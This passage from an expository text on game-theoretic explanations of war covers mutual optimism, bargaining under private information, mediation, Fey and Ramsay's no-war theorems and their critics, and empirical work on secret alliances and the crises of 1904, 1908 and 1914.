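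Japan had private information about both Russia and itself. Its intelligence service was far better than Russia's and had given the army a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia, which the army used to plan its offensive. Japan also knew more about its own forces than foreigners did. Its army had fought little, and outsiders could not easily judge what a decade of reform, training and investment had done for it. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had seen more of its army and rated it more highly than other Europeans did. This suggests that the British had information the others lacked.

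Fearon argues that Japan would have gained by convincing Russia of its strength, since almost all historians who have studied the case carefully think that Japan would have settled if Russia had compromised too. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army. Japan could have made them more convincing by explaining how it planned to win, but then Russia could have prepared, and the plan might have failed.

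The case fits the theory well, but secrecy may be only part of the explanation. The historian Ian Nish writes that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and suggests that the army's deliberate secrecy may have been one cause. A careful Russian government might also have asked why a supposedly hopeless opponent kept pressing its demands. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of victory because the other side refused to back down. He takes this as a sign that disagreements about strength may come more from limited reasoning than from military secrets.

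The political scientists Philip Streich and Jack Levy argue that there was also a commitment problem. Russia was completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let it move more troops to the Far East. Whatever Russia promised in 1904, it could have demanded more once it was stronger. The chief of staff's estimate fits this explanation, because he gave Japan an even chance only if it attacked at once.

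If Russia's ignorance of Japan's strength was the only obstacle to a settlement, proof of that strength should have produced one. If Japan also feared what Russia would do later, the proof might have won concessions from the Tsar without convincing Japan's leaders that the concessions would last.

### Why no procedure can guarantee peace

The games so far give A a single offer. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove that when the private information is about relative strength and the costs of war are low enough, no negotiating procedure can always prevent war. This holds even if the two sides exchange offers for months, hold a conference, or ask an arbitrator to propose terms.

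The revelation principle, a theorem from economics, makes it unnecessary to examine every procedure one by one. Under this theorem, any outcome that rational players reach in a game with private information can also be reached in a simpler game, where each player privately reports what it knows and does best by reporting honestly. So if no game of honest reports always ends in peace, no other procedure does either.

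The result holds under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own strength but not the other's, and both start from the same beliefs about how strong each might be.
- Both sides know what war would cost each of them.
- Each side can reject any settlement and fight, after taking into account whatever the proposed terms reveal about its opponent.
- War costs less than a certain threshold.

To find the threshold, take the strongest that A might be and ask what chance of winning it would give itself, knowing its own strength but not B's. Call this PA, and let PB be the same thing for the strongest possible B. No procedure can guarantee peace if

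PA + PB − 1 > cA + cB.

This looks like the condition under which mutual optimism rules out a deal, but it requires only that each side might be that strong, even if neither is.

The proof supposes that some procedure always ends in peace. A strong B and a weak B must then get the same share on average, because otherwise the one that got less could imitate the one that got more without risking war. That share must be at least what the strongest B expects from war, or the strongest B would fight. The same is true of A. If what the strongest A and the strongest B expect from war adds up to more than the whole prize, no procedure can always end in peace.

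In the example where B is either strong or weak, a strong B expects 0.6 from war, and A, which doesn't know B's strength, expects 0.5 − 0.3q. When q is less than one third, these add up to more than one, so no procedure can rule out war. When q is between one third and 0.6, an arbitrator could keep the peace by always proposing 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, since neither side would do better by fighting. The risk of war in that range comes from letting A make the offer, because A would gamble on offering B only 0.3, which a strong B would reject.

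Fey and Ramsay find a similar gap in a model by William Reed, in which B knows A's chance of winning and A knows only that it lies within a range. If every value in the range is equally likely, some procedure can guarantee peace when the combined costs of war are at least half the width of the range. If A makes a single offer, the costs must be at least the full width to guarantee peace.

Peace is easier to guarantee when the two sides agree on their relative strength and are unsure only about each other's resolve. An arbitrator can propose a division that matches the odds of winning. If each side has an even chance, each gets half, and both accept because fighting would bring them the same share on average, minus the damage of war. This works only because the division doesn't depend on resolve. Fey and Ramsay prove that a more resolute state can expect to do better than a less resolute one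 only if there is some risk of war. A government that cares a great deal about the prize may therefore dislike a procedure that guarantees peace.

An outside power can sometimes help by paying the two sides to settle. In the example, if q is 0.2, A expects 0.44 from war and a strong B expects 0.6, which together exceed the prize by 0.04. The outside power could add that amount on condition that they settle. But when war costs little and the possible strengths vary widely, the payment might have to be nearly as large as the prize.

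The theorem shows only that the probability of war is above zero, and a good procedure may still make war much less likely than a bad one would.

### What a mediator can still do

In the model in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015), a mediator who cannot enforce her advice to two states can do as well as an arbitrator whose decisions bind them both. She does this by controlling what each state learns about the other.

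The mediator hears from each side in confidence, then recommends terms. She chooses them so that a strong state cannot tell from them that its opponent is weak, since a state that knew this might reject the terms and fight. Suppose, in the example with a strong or weak B, that q is 0.5 and the mediator recommends 0.4 for A. A accepts because it expects only 0.35 from war on average. If she revealed that B was weak, A would expect 0.5 from war and reject the terms.

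Two states that talk directly cannot withhold information this way, because A knows whatever B admits to it. Hörner and colleagues conclude that simple forms of direct communication cannot do as well as a mediator. In an earlier version of the paper, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2011) found that a mediator improves on direct talks when the conflict is intense or the two sides have a lot of private information.

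This depends on both sides trusting the mediator to keep their secrets and to choose her recommendations as she said she would. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war may struggle to be believed when she passes on information, because she has a reason to tell each side that the other is strong. Lindsey describes Andrew Kydd's argument that a mediator who favours one side can be more credible to that side. If a mediator who favours A tells A that B will fight, A has less reason to suspect she is saying it just to make A give way.

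## Whether two rational sides can both expect to gain from war

A mediator can keep the peace by controlling what each government learns about the other, but governments also learn from the crisis itself. If a rival that knows its own army well is ready to fight, that suggests its army is good. Some theorists conclude that two rational governments could not both go to war expecting to gain from it, because each would treat the other's confidence as bad news. If they are right, Blainey's explanation of war applies only to leaders who reason badly.

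### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior and each one's probability for some event is common knowledge, the two probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and never tell each other what it was.

Suppose the two sides share a common prior, and it is common knowledge that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.4. In every situation consistent with what is common knowledge, A's evidence leads it to 0.7, so A's average chance of winning across those situations is 0.7. B's evidence leads it to 0.4 in every one of them, so the same average must also be 0.4. A common prior gives only one average, so the two estimates cannot both be common knowledge.

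Common knowledge is a strong requirement, and two sides can know each other's estimates without meeting it. The following example adapts one by the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis. Someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and A wins the war unless the card is a 3 or a 4. A's spies report whether the card is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and B's spies report whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Both governments know how the reports work. Suppose the card is a 1.

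A puts its chance of winning at 2/3 because it knows the card is 1, 2 or 3. B knows only that the card is from 1 to 4, so it gives each side an even chance. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 7/6, which rules out a deal if the combined cost of war is less than 1/6 of the prize. Each side can also work out the other's estimate. A knows that B's spies must have reported 1–4. B knows that A's spies reported either 1–3 or 4–6, and A's estimate would be 2/3 in both cases, so neither side has a reason to change its own estimate.

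The disagreement is still not common knowledge, because B thinks the card might be a 4. If it were a 4, A would think it might be a 5 or a 6, and if it were a 5 or a 6, B would be certain that A would win.

If the two governments honestly announced their estimates in turn, they would soon agree. A says 2/3, which rules out 7, 8 and 9. B says 1/2, which rules out 5 and 6. A then says 2/3 again. B learns that the card is not a 4, because if it were, A would have known it was sure to lose, and B raises its estimate of A's chance to 2/3. But rivals in a crisis have reasons to lie about their estimates, so they may not reach agreement.

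Economists used similar reasoning to study markets. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) summarizes their "no-trade theorems" as showing that two people cannot have common knowledge that both will gain from trading a risky asset. Suppose an owner offers a share for $50 to an investor who thinks it is worth $60. If the owner is selling only because the owner thinks the share is worth less than $50, the investor should wonder what the owner knows. People do trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, but a trade based only on different information should fall through.

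### Why nobody plays, even with a six

Fey and Ramsay apply this reasoning to war with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. Each then says whether to play, without knowing the other's answer. If both agree, the higher number wins. The winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a tie is worth nothing. Each player also pays a fee of less than 1/6. If either refuses, both get 0.

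Suppose Alice rolls a 4 and considers only her own die. Bob's number is lower in three cases out of six and higher in two, so she expects to gain 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6, which is more than the fee. She expects to gain more with a 5 or a 6, and to lose with a 3 or less. If Bob reasons the same way, they play whenever both roll at least a 4. They are then like two governments that have each received good reports about their own armies.

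But the game goes ahead only if Bob agrees, so Alice should consider which rolls would lead him to agree. The table shows her expected gain before the fee, depending on which rolls Bob would play.

| Alice's roll | Bob plays any roll | Bob plays 4, 5 or 6 | Bob plays 5 or 6 | Bob plays only a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

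If Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she refuses to play it. Bob does the same. Now each knows that the other plays only a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and neither plays it. A player with a 6 cannot lose, but the only opponent who would accept also has a 6, and both would pay the fee for a certain tie, so nobody plays.

The argument depends on each player trusting the other to reason as far as they do. If Alice believes Bob would naively play a 4, she should play her 6, because she expects to gain 2/3 minus the fee. A government that thinks its rival is overconfident is in a similar position.

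### Fey and Ramsay's theorem

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own, and show that war never occurs in one under these premises:

- The two sides have a common prior, and each draws every conclusion that its information allows.
- War is costly to both sides, while a settlement divides the whole prize between them.
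- War needs both sides' consent, so it breaks out only if both stand firm.
- Either side can secure a settlement by choosing to negotiate, even if the other stands firm.
- The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts, such as the quality of each army, but not on how the two sides behave in the crisis.
- War is a public event, so when it is about to happen, this is common knowledge.

The proof resembles Aumann's. Take all the situations in which the two sides would fight. In each of them, A must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement, or it would negotiate instead. So across these situations A's average chance of winning is at least its average share of the settlement plus its average cost of fighting. The same is true of B. Adding the two together gives

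A's chance + B's chance ≥ A's share + B's share + combined costs.

The two sides' chances of winning add up to one, and so do their shares of what is in dispute. Both could therefore expect to gain from war only if their combined costs were zero or less. Because war is costly, they cannot both expect to gain.

Fey and Ramsay chose these premises to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and they do not claim that every crisis meets them. They argue that if a war can break out while one side would rather settle, something other than mutual optimism must explain it.

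They give an example of a war that the premise about crisis behaviour excludes. Suppose both sides know that they are evenly matched. If both negotiate, each gets half the prize. If only one negotiates, it has in effect given in, and the other gets everything. If both stand firm, they fight. As long as war costs each side less than half the prize, each does better by standing firm whatever the other does. Both therefore stand firm and go to war, even though they agree about their relative strength.

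The theorem also covers some leaders who reason imperfectly. For example, a leader may notice a report that the army is in good shape but fail to see that the lack of such a report means it is not. Fey and Ramsay show that leaders who ignore bad news in this way still do not fight, provided they never rule out what is actually true and their mistakes follow a regular pattern. They also give examples of leaders who break one of these conditions and go to war.

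### Whether a state can impose peace

The most disputed premise is that either side can secure a settlement. Slantchev and Tarar object in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that no state can impose peace on an opponent that prefers war.

In their example, each side has an even chance of winning and war costs each a quarter of the prize, so each expects 1/4 from fighting. Both know all this. The settlement gives A 4/5 and B 1/5, so B would rather fight. But under Fey and Ramsay's premises, A can choose to negotiate, and B then has to accept its 1/5. Peace here does not depend on what either side infers about the other. In an ordinary bargaining model, A would have to offer B at least 1/4 to avoid war.

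Slantchev and Tarar attribute the problem to comparing war with trade. An investor who declines a trade keeps what she has, and the other investor cannot punish her for declining, but a state that declines to fight may have to make concessions because its rival can attack.

They also argue that willingness to fight in a crisis means something different from willingness to trade in a market. Suppose a handshake could seal either a trade or a war. In the market, only someone who thinks the trade favours him holds out his hand, so the gesture reveals what he knows. In a crisis, a weak state may also hold out its hand, hoping that its opponent will offer concessions before shaking it. Its opponent therefore learns less from the gesture than Alice learns from Bob's agreement to play.

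Fey and Ramsay argue in their defence that two governments on the brink of war could use a hot line. If both know they are about to fight, at least one should want to call with a proposal the other would accept. In the take-it-or-leave-it model, A learns from B's refusal that B is strong, so A would now like to offer more. Fey and Ramsay say that only the rules of the game prevent A from doing so.

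Slantchev and Tarar reply that a hot line that could always stop a war would remove A's reason to concede anything. If A is content with the present division and can prevent war by continuing to talk, it will talk forever, leaving B with less than it could expect from fighting. They think a dissatisfied state would eventually attack, so a sensible model must have a last moment after which war follows.

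They also show that A can remain hopeful after a refusal. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and war costs each side 0.1. A does best by offering 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses, A thinks that the two stronger possibilities are equally likely. Given one more final offer, A would offer 0.4 and risk war again, because the 0.65 that would satisfy the strongest B is too generous. (This leaves out the possibility that a weak B, expecting a second offer, would refuse the first.)

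Slantchev and Tarar are right that Fey and Ramsay's theorem depends heavily on its premise. The theorem is a good guide where either side can hold on to acceptable terms, but much less so where one side has to make concessions to avoid war without knowing how much the other will accept.

### Two meanings of optimism

Slantchev and Tarar claim that in the standard bargaining model, war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic. They call B, the side that receives the offer, optimistic when it is strong. They call A, the side that makes the offer, optimistic when it thinks B is unlikely enough to be strong that a low offer is worth the risk.

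In the earlier example, where war costs each side 0.1 and a strong B has a 0.7 chance of winning, A gambles if it believes the probability that B is strong is 0.6 or less. The table compares definitions of mutual optimism in that example when B really is strong.

| A's probability that B is strong | A's estimate of its own chance | Sum of the two sides' estimates | Would any deal suit both? | Both optimistic, by Slantchev and Tarar's definition? | Outcome |
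|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 1.24 | No | Yes | War |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.15 | Yes | Yes | War |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.06 | Yes | No | Peace |

If mutual optimism means that the two estimates add up to more than one, it is present in every row, but war occurs in only two. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay use a stricter definition for bargaining models, which requires that no deal would suit both sides. Only the first row meets it, so by this definition the war in the second row happens without mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar's definition matches the outcome in every row, but under it A counts as optimistic in the second row even though A thinks it would probably lose.

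Fey and Ramsay object that optimism and war coincide by definition in Slantchev and Tarar's model, which sets the threshold for A's optimism exactly where A starts making the offer that can lead to war. They also object that B has nothing to be optimistic about, because it already knows its true chance of winning. In their view, a model of mutual optimism must leave both sides uncertain.

They then add a tiny chance that A is slightly stronger or weaker than B expects. A weak B must now sometimes refuse A's offer and fight, so war no longer coincides exactly with mutual optimism. The damage is limited because the probability of such a war shrinks to zero along with B's uncertainty.

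The mismatch is larger when both sides are very uncertain. In another of Fey and Ramsay's models, each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and neither knows the other's type. Suppose a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8, equally strong sides have even odds, and each side loses 0.05 of the prize's value by fighting. A strong side then expects 0.6 of the prize's value from war and a weak side expects 0.3, so their expectations add up to more than the whole prize only when both are strong. But A never makes an offer that a strong B would accept, so a strong B fights a weak A as well as a strong one, although B and the weak A would both have preferred some division of the prize to war.

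The circularity objection is sound and refutes the claim that war occurs *exactly* when both sides are optimistic, but it does not refute the mechanism by which optimism leads to war. In the standard model, A hopes that B is weak and so makes a demand that a strong B refuses. A would not have made that demand if it had known B was strong.

### When one side can start a war alone

In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) drop the premise that war needs both sides' consent and study crises in which either side can attack. Their first example concerns a new weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each side is equally likely to be able to attack with it, to have only a defence against it, or to have neither. The table gives a side's chance of winning.

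| What the side has | Rival can attack with the weapon | Rival has only the defence | Rival has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Only the defence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Peace gives each side half of what is in dispute. A side with the weapon or the defence has an average chance of winning of about 0.57, so war looks better than peace if it costs less than about 0.07. A side with neither has an average chance of only 0.37. In the only equilibrium, a side attacks if it has the weapon and otherwise keeps the peace.

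When both sides have only the defence, each initially expects to gain from war, but neither attacks, because a side's decision matters only if its rival is not going to attack anyway. A rival that holds back does not have the weapon, so the defence is useless and the odds are even. Mutual optimism is therefore not sufficient for war. It is also not necessary, because a side with the weapon attacks a side with neither weapon nor defence, which never expected to gain from fighting.

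In a second example, even two pessimistic sides can fight. Each side has a one-in-three chance of a hidden weakness. A sound side beats a weak one with probability 0.65, and all other fights are even. A sound side's average chance of winning is therefore 0.55, so if war costs each side between 0.05 and 0.15 of the prize, neither prefers it to half the prize. Peace is one equilibrium, but war can also break out if each side expects any sound rival to attack. A sound side then reasons that its choice matters only if its rival is holding back, which would mean the rival is weak, so it attacks. War breaks out unless both sides are weak, so its probability is 8/9. The same countries could also remain at peace, so this war happens because each expects an attack.

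Fey and Ramsay study crises in which either side can start a war. They prove that in every such crisis, if war occurs in an equilibrium where neither side chooses at random, it also occurs in some situations without mutual optimism. Optimism on one side is enough to create some risk of war. They compare this to two students who share an office, where either can turn on the light. The light may be on when both are in, but it doesn't take both of them to explain it, since either could have turned it on alone.

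Requiring a cause to be necessary or sufficient is a demanding test. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it still causes many cases. Mutual optimism could likewise cause some wars, or make others more likely, without being present in every war. Still, Fey and Ramsay's results show that finding that both governments were confident just before a war does not establish that their confidence caused it.

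### Fighting from resolve

In the dice game, Bob's only reason to play is that he has rolled a high number. In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, the political scientist Alexandre Debs argues that a state may also attack because it cares so much about the stakes that it will fight even though it expects to lose. Its rival then cannot tell whether the state is eager to fight because it has good news about its own army or because its resolve is high.

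Learning that an opponent is about to attack can greatly change a government's beliefs about its chances of winning. Suppose two governments, A and B, are each equally likely to have good or bad news about their own army. If only one has good news, it wins with probability 0.8. Otherwise the odds are even. A has good news and learns that B is about to attack.

- If B would attack only with good news of its own, A must lower its estimate to 0.5, just as a player with a 6 in the dice game must expect a tie.
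- If half of all governments are so resolute that they would attack whatever their news, there is still one chance in three that B's news is bad. A puts its chance at 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.6.

If B also has good news and reasons the same way about A, their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.2, although each knows the other is about to attack. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem because neither knows the other's estimate. A knows only that B will attack, which B might do even with little hope of winning.

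High resolve alone cannot produce war under Fey and Ramsay's original premises, because their theorem already allows for each side's cost of fighting being secret. In the example, a resolute government with bad news has a 0.3 chance of winning, so it would do better to accept half the prize if it could. It attacks only if the available peace is much worse than that, or if it values something besides the prize, such as its honour. Debs's solution is therefore most convincing when one side sees the available settlement as a humiliation.

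### The July Crisis of 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. The Austrian government accused Serbian officials of involvement. In early July Kaiser Wilhelm II and Bethmann Hollweg promised to support whatever Austria decided to do about Serbia. On 23 July Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline. Serbia accepted most of the demands but would not let Austrian officials take part in an investigation on its soil. Austria declared war on 28 July. It rejected negotiation and began bombarding Belgrade the next day (Herwig 2011, *Military Doomsday Machine?*).

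Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector. Many German officials expected Russia to back down, as it had in a Balkan crisis five years earlier, and they discounted its warnings that it would fight. This part of the crisis fits Fearon's account of why even a sincere warning is hard to believe.

Tsar Nicholas II ordered a general mobilization on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day. Germany's war plan required a quick victory over France before Russia could bring its full strength to the front, so its generals would not wait while Russia mobilized. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. When German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, Britain joined the war.

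Russia's general mobilization made a European war certain, and Debs notes that both Russia's French allies and its German enemies celebrated it. If Russia mobilized because it had good news about its army, its enemies had no reason to be pleased. Debs argues that Russian officials preferred war because their resolve was high, even though they were not confident of winning. Backing down would have meant abandoning Serbia. The Germans could therefore learn that Russia was willing to fight without becoming less confident of winning.

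Debs also thinks that the German and French leaders celebrated because their enemies' decisions to go to war justified their own plans to attack. Bethmann Hollweg had wanted Russia to mobilize first so that Germans would see it as the aggressor. If so, the celebrations partly reflected relief and are less clear evidence that each side expected an easy victory.

Debs adds that leaders have political reasons to predict a quick victory whatever they believe. Doing so protects their honour and encourages their troops, so the enemy has good reason to discount these predictions. This helps explain how both sides could remain optimistic, but it also makes his account hard to test, because historians must discount the predictions too. Private estimates by ministers and generals would be better evidence than speeches or cheering crowds.

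It is also possible that the leaders in 1914 failed to draw the inferences a rational player would. Herwig argues that small groups of men in each capital chose war deliberately, on grounds of realpolitik. That counts against the idea that the war was an accident, but a leader can choose war deliberately and still misread his opponent. Some German leaders also feared that Russia would soon become much stronger, which would have given them a reason to fight even if both sides had agreed about each side's chances of winning.

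### When the two sides start from different beliefs

Every result so far that rules out war assumes a common prior. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that without one, war may occur even if their other premises hold. They cite a 2004 model by the political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, in which two sides without a common prior can end up at war.

Suppose two governments, A and B, have shared all their secrets but started from different views about whether a new kind of weapon will work. A learns nothing new from B's willingness to fight, because it already knew that B doubted the weapon, and it thinks B is mistaken. B thinks the same of A. They can therefore have common knowledge that they disagree, and each may expect the war to prove its own view right.

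Fey and Ramsay argue that different priors are not really a separate explanation from faulty reasoning. They prove that any model in which rational sides have different priors is equivalent to one in which the sides share a prior but reason faultily, and vice versa. Each side's choices have the same expected payoffs in both models. They prefer to assume faulty reasoning because it at least describes where the disagreement comes from, while a model with different priors assumes the disagreement from the start.

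The proof shows that the two kinds of model predict the same behaviour. It does not show that people with different priors are irrational, because rules for updating beliefs do not determine which beliefs to start with. Two governments could begin with different views about an untested weapon without either making an obvious mistake. Still, a theorist who can choose any priors can explain almost any war, so assuming different priors is useful only with independent evidence of what each side believed before the crisis.

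### The claim that survives

Blainey's claim fails in its simplest form, in which two rational governments fight because each is optimistic about its chances. If the governments share a common prior and either can secure a settlement, they will not fight once it is common knowledge that both intend to.

Private information about relative strength can still lead rational governments to war when peace requires one side to make an offer without knowing what the other will accept, or when either can attack alone. Mutual optimism can contribute to such wars, and it can last until the fighting starts if high resolve hides what each side knows or if the two sides have different prior beliefs. But some of these wars can occur when only one government is optimistic, or when neither is, so a government cannot rule out war just because it knows its rival is pessimistic.

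## Evidence from how wars begin and end

The models show how disagreement about relative strength could contribute to a war, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers would need both governments' private estimates, from crises that ended peacefully as well as from wars.

### Why private beliefs are hard to study

Few governments put a number on their chance of victory, and those that do usually keep it secret for decades. The Japanese chief of staff who gave even odds in 1904 was unusually precise. Speeches are poor evidence of what leaders expect, because leaders have reasons to sound confident whatever they think. Inferring expectations from a war's outcome is also risky, because signs of overconfidence are easier to notice in a country that lost than in one that won.

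If the theory is right, publicly available data will probably explain little about why wars begin. If a researcher can look up the size of two armies, the two governments could probably do so too, and would have adjusted their demands. In the theory, war results from information that at least one government lacked, and researchers often lack it too.

Archives sometimes provide evidence of what leaders believed. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, used declassified documents about Cold War crises involving the United States to measure leaders' certainty about an opponent's military. He argues that leaders' certainty favours peace when their information justifies that certainty, but can make war more likely when they claim more precision than their information allows. According to Schub, this mistake is most common when leaders have no combat experience, or when the officials who run diplomacy have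 no part in preparing the estimates. But mutual optimism depends on both sides' beliefs, and American documents record only those of one side.

### Secret allies as hidden strength

The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub took a different approach in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). They looked for a fact that should have made the two sides' estimates differ, and chose secret alliances. A state with a secret ally knows it can call on extra troops, and its rival does not. Morale and war plans can also be secret, but historians have no good way to compare them across hundreds of disputes. An alliance usually leaves a dated treaty, and historians can measure the ally's strength.

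Suppose A and B each have 10 units of military capability, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. A has a secret ally with another 10 units. A therefore puts its chance at 20/30, or 0.67, while B puts its chance at 10/20, or 0.5. The estimates add up to 1.17, which rules out a deal if the combined costs of war are less than 0.17 of the prize. If B also had a secret ally of the same size, the sum would be 1.33, although each side's true chance would be 0.5.

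Bas and Schub combined three data sets:

- The Composite Index of National Capabilities scores each country's power from figures such as its population, industry, military spending and number of troops.
- The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions data set lists alliances and indicates whether their provisions were secret.
- The Militarized Interstate Disputes data set lists cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Bas and Schub looked at the year each dispute began and at the states that were in it from the start.

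For each pair of states, A and B, they added the scores of A's public and secret allies to A's own, leaving out any ally that A shared with B. They then estimated how strong B would look to A, counting B's public allies and a guess at its secret help. From these two figures they estimated A's chance of winning as A would see it, then did the same for B and added the two chances. The sum exceeds one when a state has secret help that its rival hasn't allowed for. It can also fall below one, presumably when each side overestimates the other's secret help.

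The study's statistical models controlled for the two states' relative power, proximity, types of government and any existing alliance between them. In these models, mutual optimism raised the likelihood of a dispute from 2.7 to 4.3 per cent, an increase of about three-fifths. Raising the sum of the two estimates from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the likelihood from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent, about a fifth. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, the true effect may be larger because the data omit undiscovered secret alliances and public alliances with secret clauses.

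The main difficulty is that governments expecting trouble with a neighbour have a reason to seek secret allies, so the alliance and the later dispute may both result from the same hostility. The control variables cover power and geography, but not what a government expected when it signed the treaty.

A secret ally might also embolden a state regardless of what its rival believes. A public ally emboldens a state too, but the rival can see the alliance and offer better terms. A good test of the theory would therefore compare secret allies with public ones of the same strength. Even then, any difference might come from one side's confidence alone, which Fey and Ramsay showed can be enough to create a risk of war.

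The study also explains militarized disputes, most of which never become wars. It is still the most direct statistical evidence for the mechanism, because it measures something that one side knew and the other probably did not. But it concerns only private information and does not show how often wishful thinking causes disagreement.

### The Bosnian crisis of 1908–09

In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina. It had occupied the two provinces for thirty years, although they still formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Serbia, which hoped to have them one day, mobilized troops and demanded compensation. Serbia expected help from Russia, and Austria-Hungary expected help from Germany.

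Bas and Schub use the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 to illustrate their argument. In their view, Serbia did not know how fully Germany was committed to Austria-Hungary, so each side could believe it belonged to the stronger coalition, and these different expectations made the crisis worse. In March 1909 Germany bluntly told Russia to accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. Russia had not recovered from its defeat by Japan and gave way, and Serbia then had to do the same.

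The dispute ended soon after Germany made its support plain, which fits the theory. But Germany and Austria-Hungary had published their 1879 treaty in 1888, so everyone could read that Germany had promised to help if Russia attacked its ally. Outsiders could not know what Germany would do if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia first and Russia then stepped in. In January 1909 the German chief of staff privately assured his Austrian counterpart that Germany would mobilize in that case. Serbia and Russia therefore knew about the alliance but were unsure of Germany's resolve.

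### Uncertainty without disagreement

Uncertainty about who would win a war differs from disagreement about it. If governments A and B both put A's chance of winning at 0.5, they are as uncertain as they could be, but they agree. If A puts its chance at 0.95 and B puts A's chance at 0.05, they disagree almost completely because each is nearly certain it would win.

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, found that uncertainty about a war's outcome is associated with peace. They argue that when several states are about equally strong, any of them could join a war and change the result, so a government considering an attack has reason to be careful. A state far stronger than the rest can be confident of winning whoever joins in.

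Bas and Schub measured uncertainty by how evenly capabilities were spread among the states that might matter in a given conflict, giving stronger states more weight. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports their results. When uncertainty across the international system rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the probability of conflict fell from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent. In a separate analysis of conflicts per year, the expected number fell from about 11 to less than one. They also measured uncertainty within each of five world regions. Higher regional uncertainty cut the expected number of conflicts there to about a quarter, but its effect on the probability of a conflict was not statistically significant in some models.

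The estimated probability of conflict falls by a little over a third, while the estimated yearly count falls by more than nine-tenths. The analyses measure different things, but a gap that large suggests that the strength of the effect depends heavily on the choice of model. The measure is also based on the distribution of power, not on what leaders thought. Periods when several great powers were evenly matched may have been peaceful for other reasons.

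Blainey thought that an even balance of power invites disagreement, but he was writing about the two states in a dispute. Bas and Schub measure the balance among all the states that might join in, so their result does not necessarily contradict his view. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018), published in the *Journal of Peace Research*, argues that doubts about outsiders can instead make fighting more likely, by leading rivals to form inconsistent estimates of each other's strength and resolve. Such doubts should encourage caution if both rivals share them, but become dangerous if each assumes that the outsider will favour its own side.

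### How fighting can change beliefs

If Blainey is right that wars end when the two sides agree about their relative strength, fighting should gradually remove the disagreement that caused it. This process is easier to study than beliefs before a war because battles leave records.

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, modeled two states that bargain and fight at the same time. They take turns proposing a division, and after each refusal they fight a battle over a military objective. The war ends when they agree or when one side has lost every objective. One state knows its chance of winning each battle, but the other does not. If both knew it, they would settle immediately.

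To see how battles change beliefs, take again the B that is either strong or weak, where war costs each side 0.1. A makes the low offer only if it thinks the probability that B is strong is 0.6 or less. Suppose that a strong B wins each battle with probability 0.7 and a weak B with probability 0.4, and that A begins by thinking the two equally likely. If B wins the first battle, Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence, puts A's new probability that B is strong at

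(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.64.

A now does better by offering what a strong B would accept, so the war can end. If A wins the first battle instead, its probability that B is strong drops to 0.33, and B has to win the next two battles to bring it above 0.6. (This treats the odds and costs of the remaining war as unchanged by each battle.)

The two sides can settle before they fully agree. After B's single victory, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.41 and a strong B puts its own at 0.7, which still add up to 1.11. A's beliefs only had to change enough to alter its offer. Slantchev's principle of convergence is that fighting stops being useful once the two sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome is, closely enough to reach a settlement, even if they disagree on who would eventually win.

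In Slantchev's model, a state learns about its enemy's strength from both battles and bargaining. Battles are imprecise evidence because a general can win by luck, but nobody can fake a victory. Offers are easier to manipulate but can reveal more. If the enemy rejects terms that a weak enemy would accept, the state can immediately infer that its enemy is strong.

Slantchev concluded that a state may start a war it expects to lose if its rival overestimates its strength, because the rival may offer good terms after a little fighting. He therefore thought political scientists had paid too much attention to how both sides could expect victory. Slantchev and Tarar's later defence of mutual optimism is compatible with this view, because their definition of it does not require both sides to expect victory.

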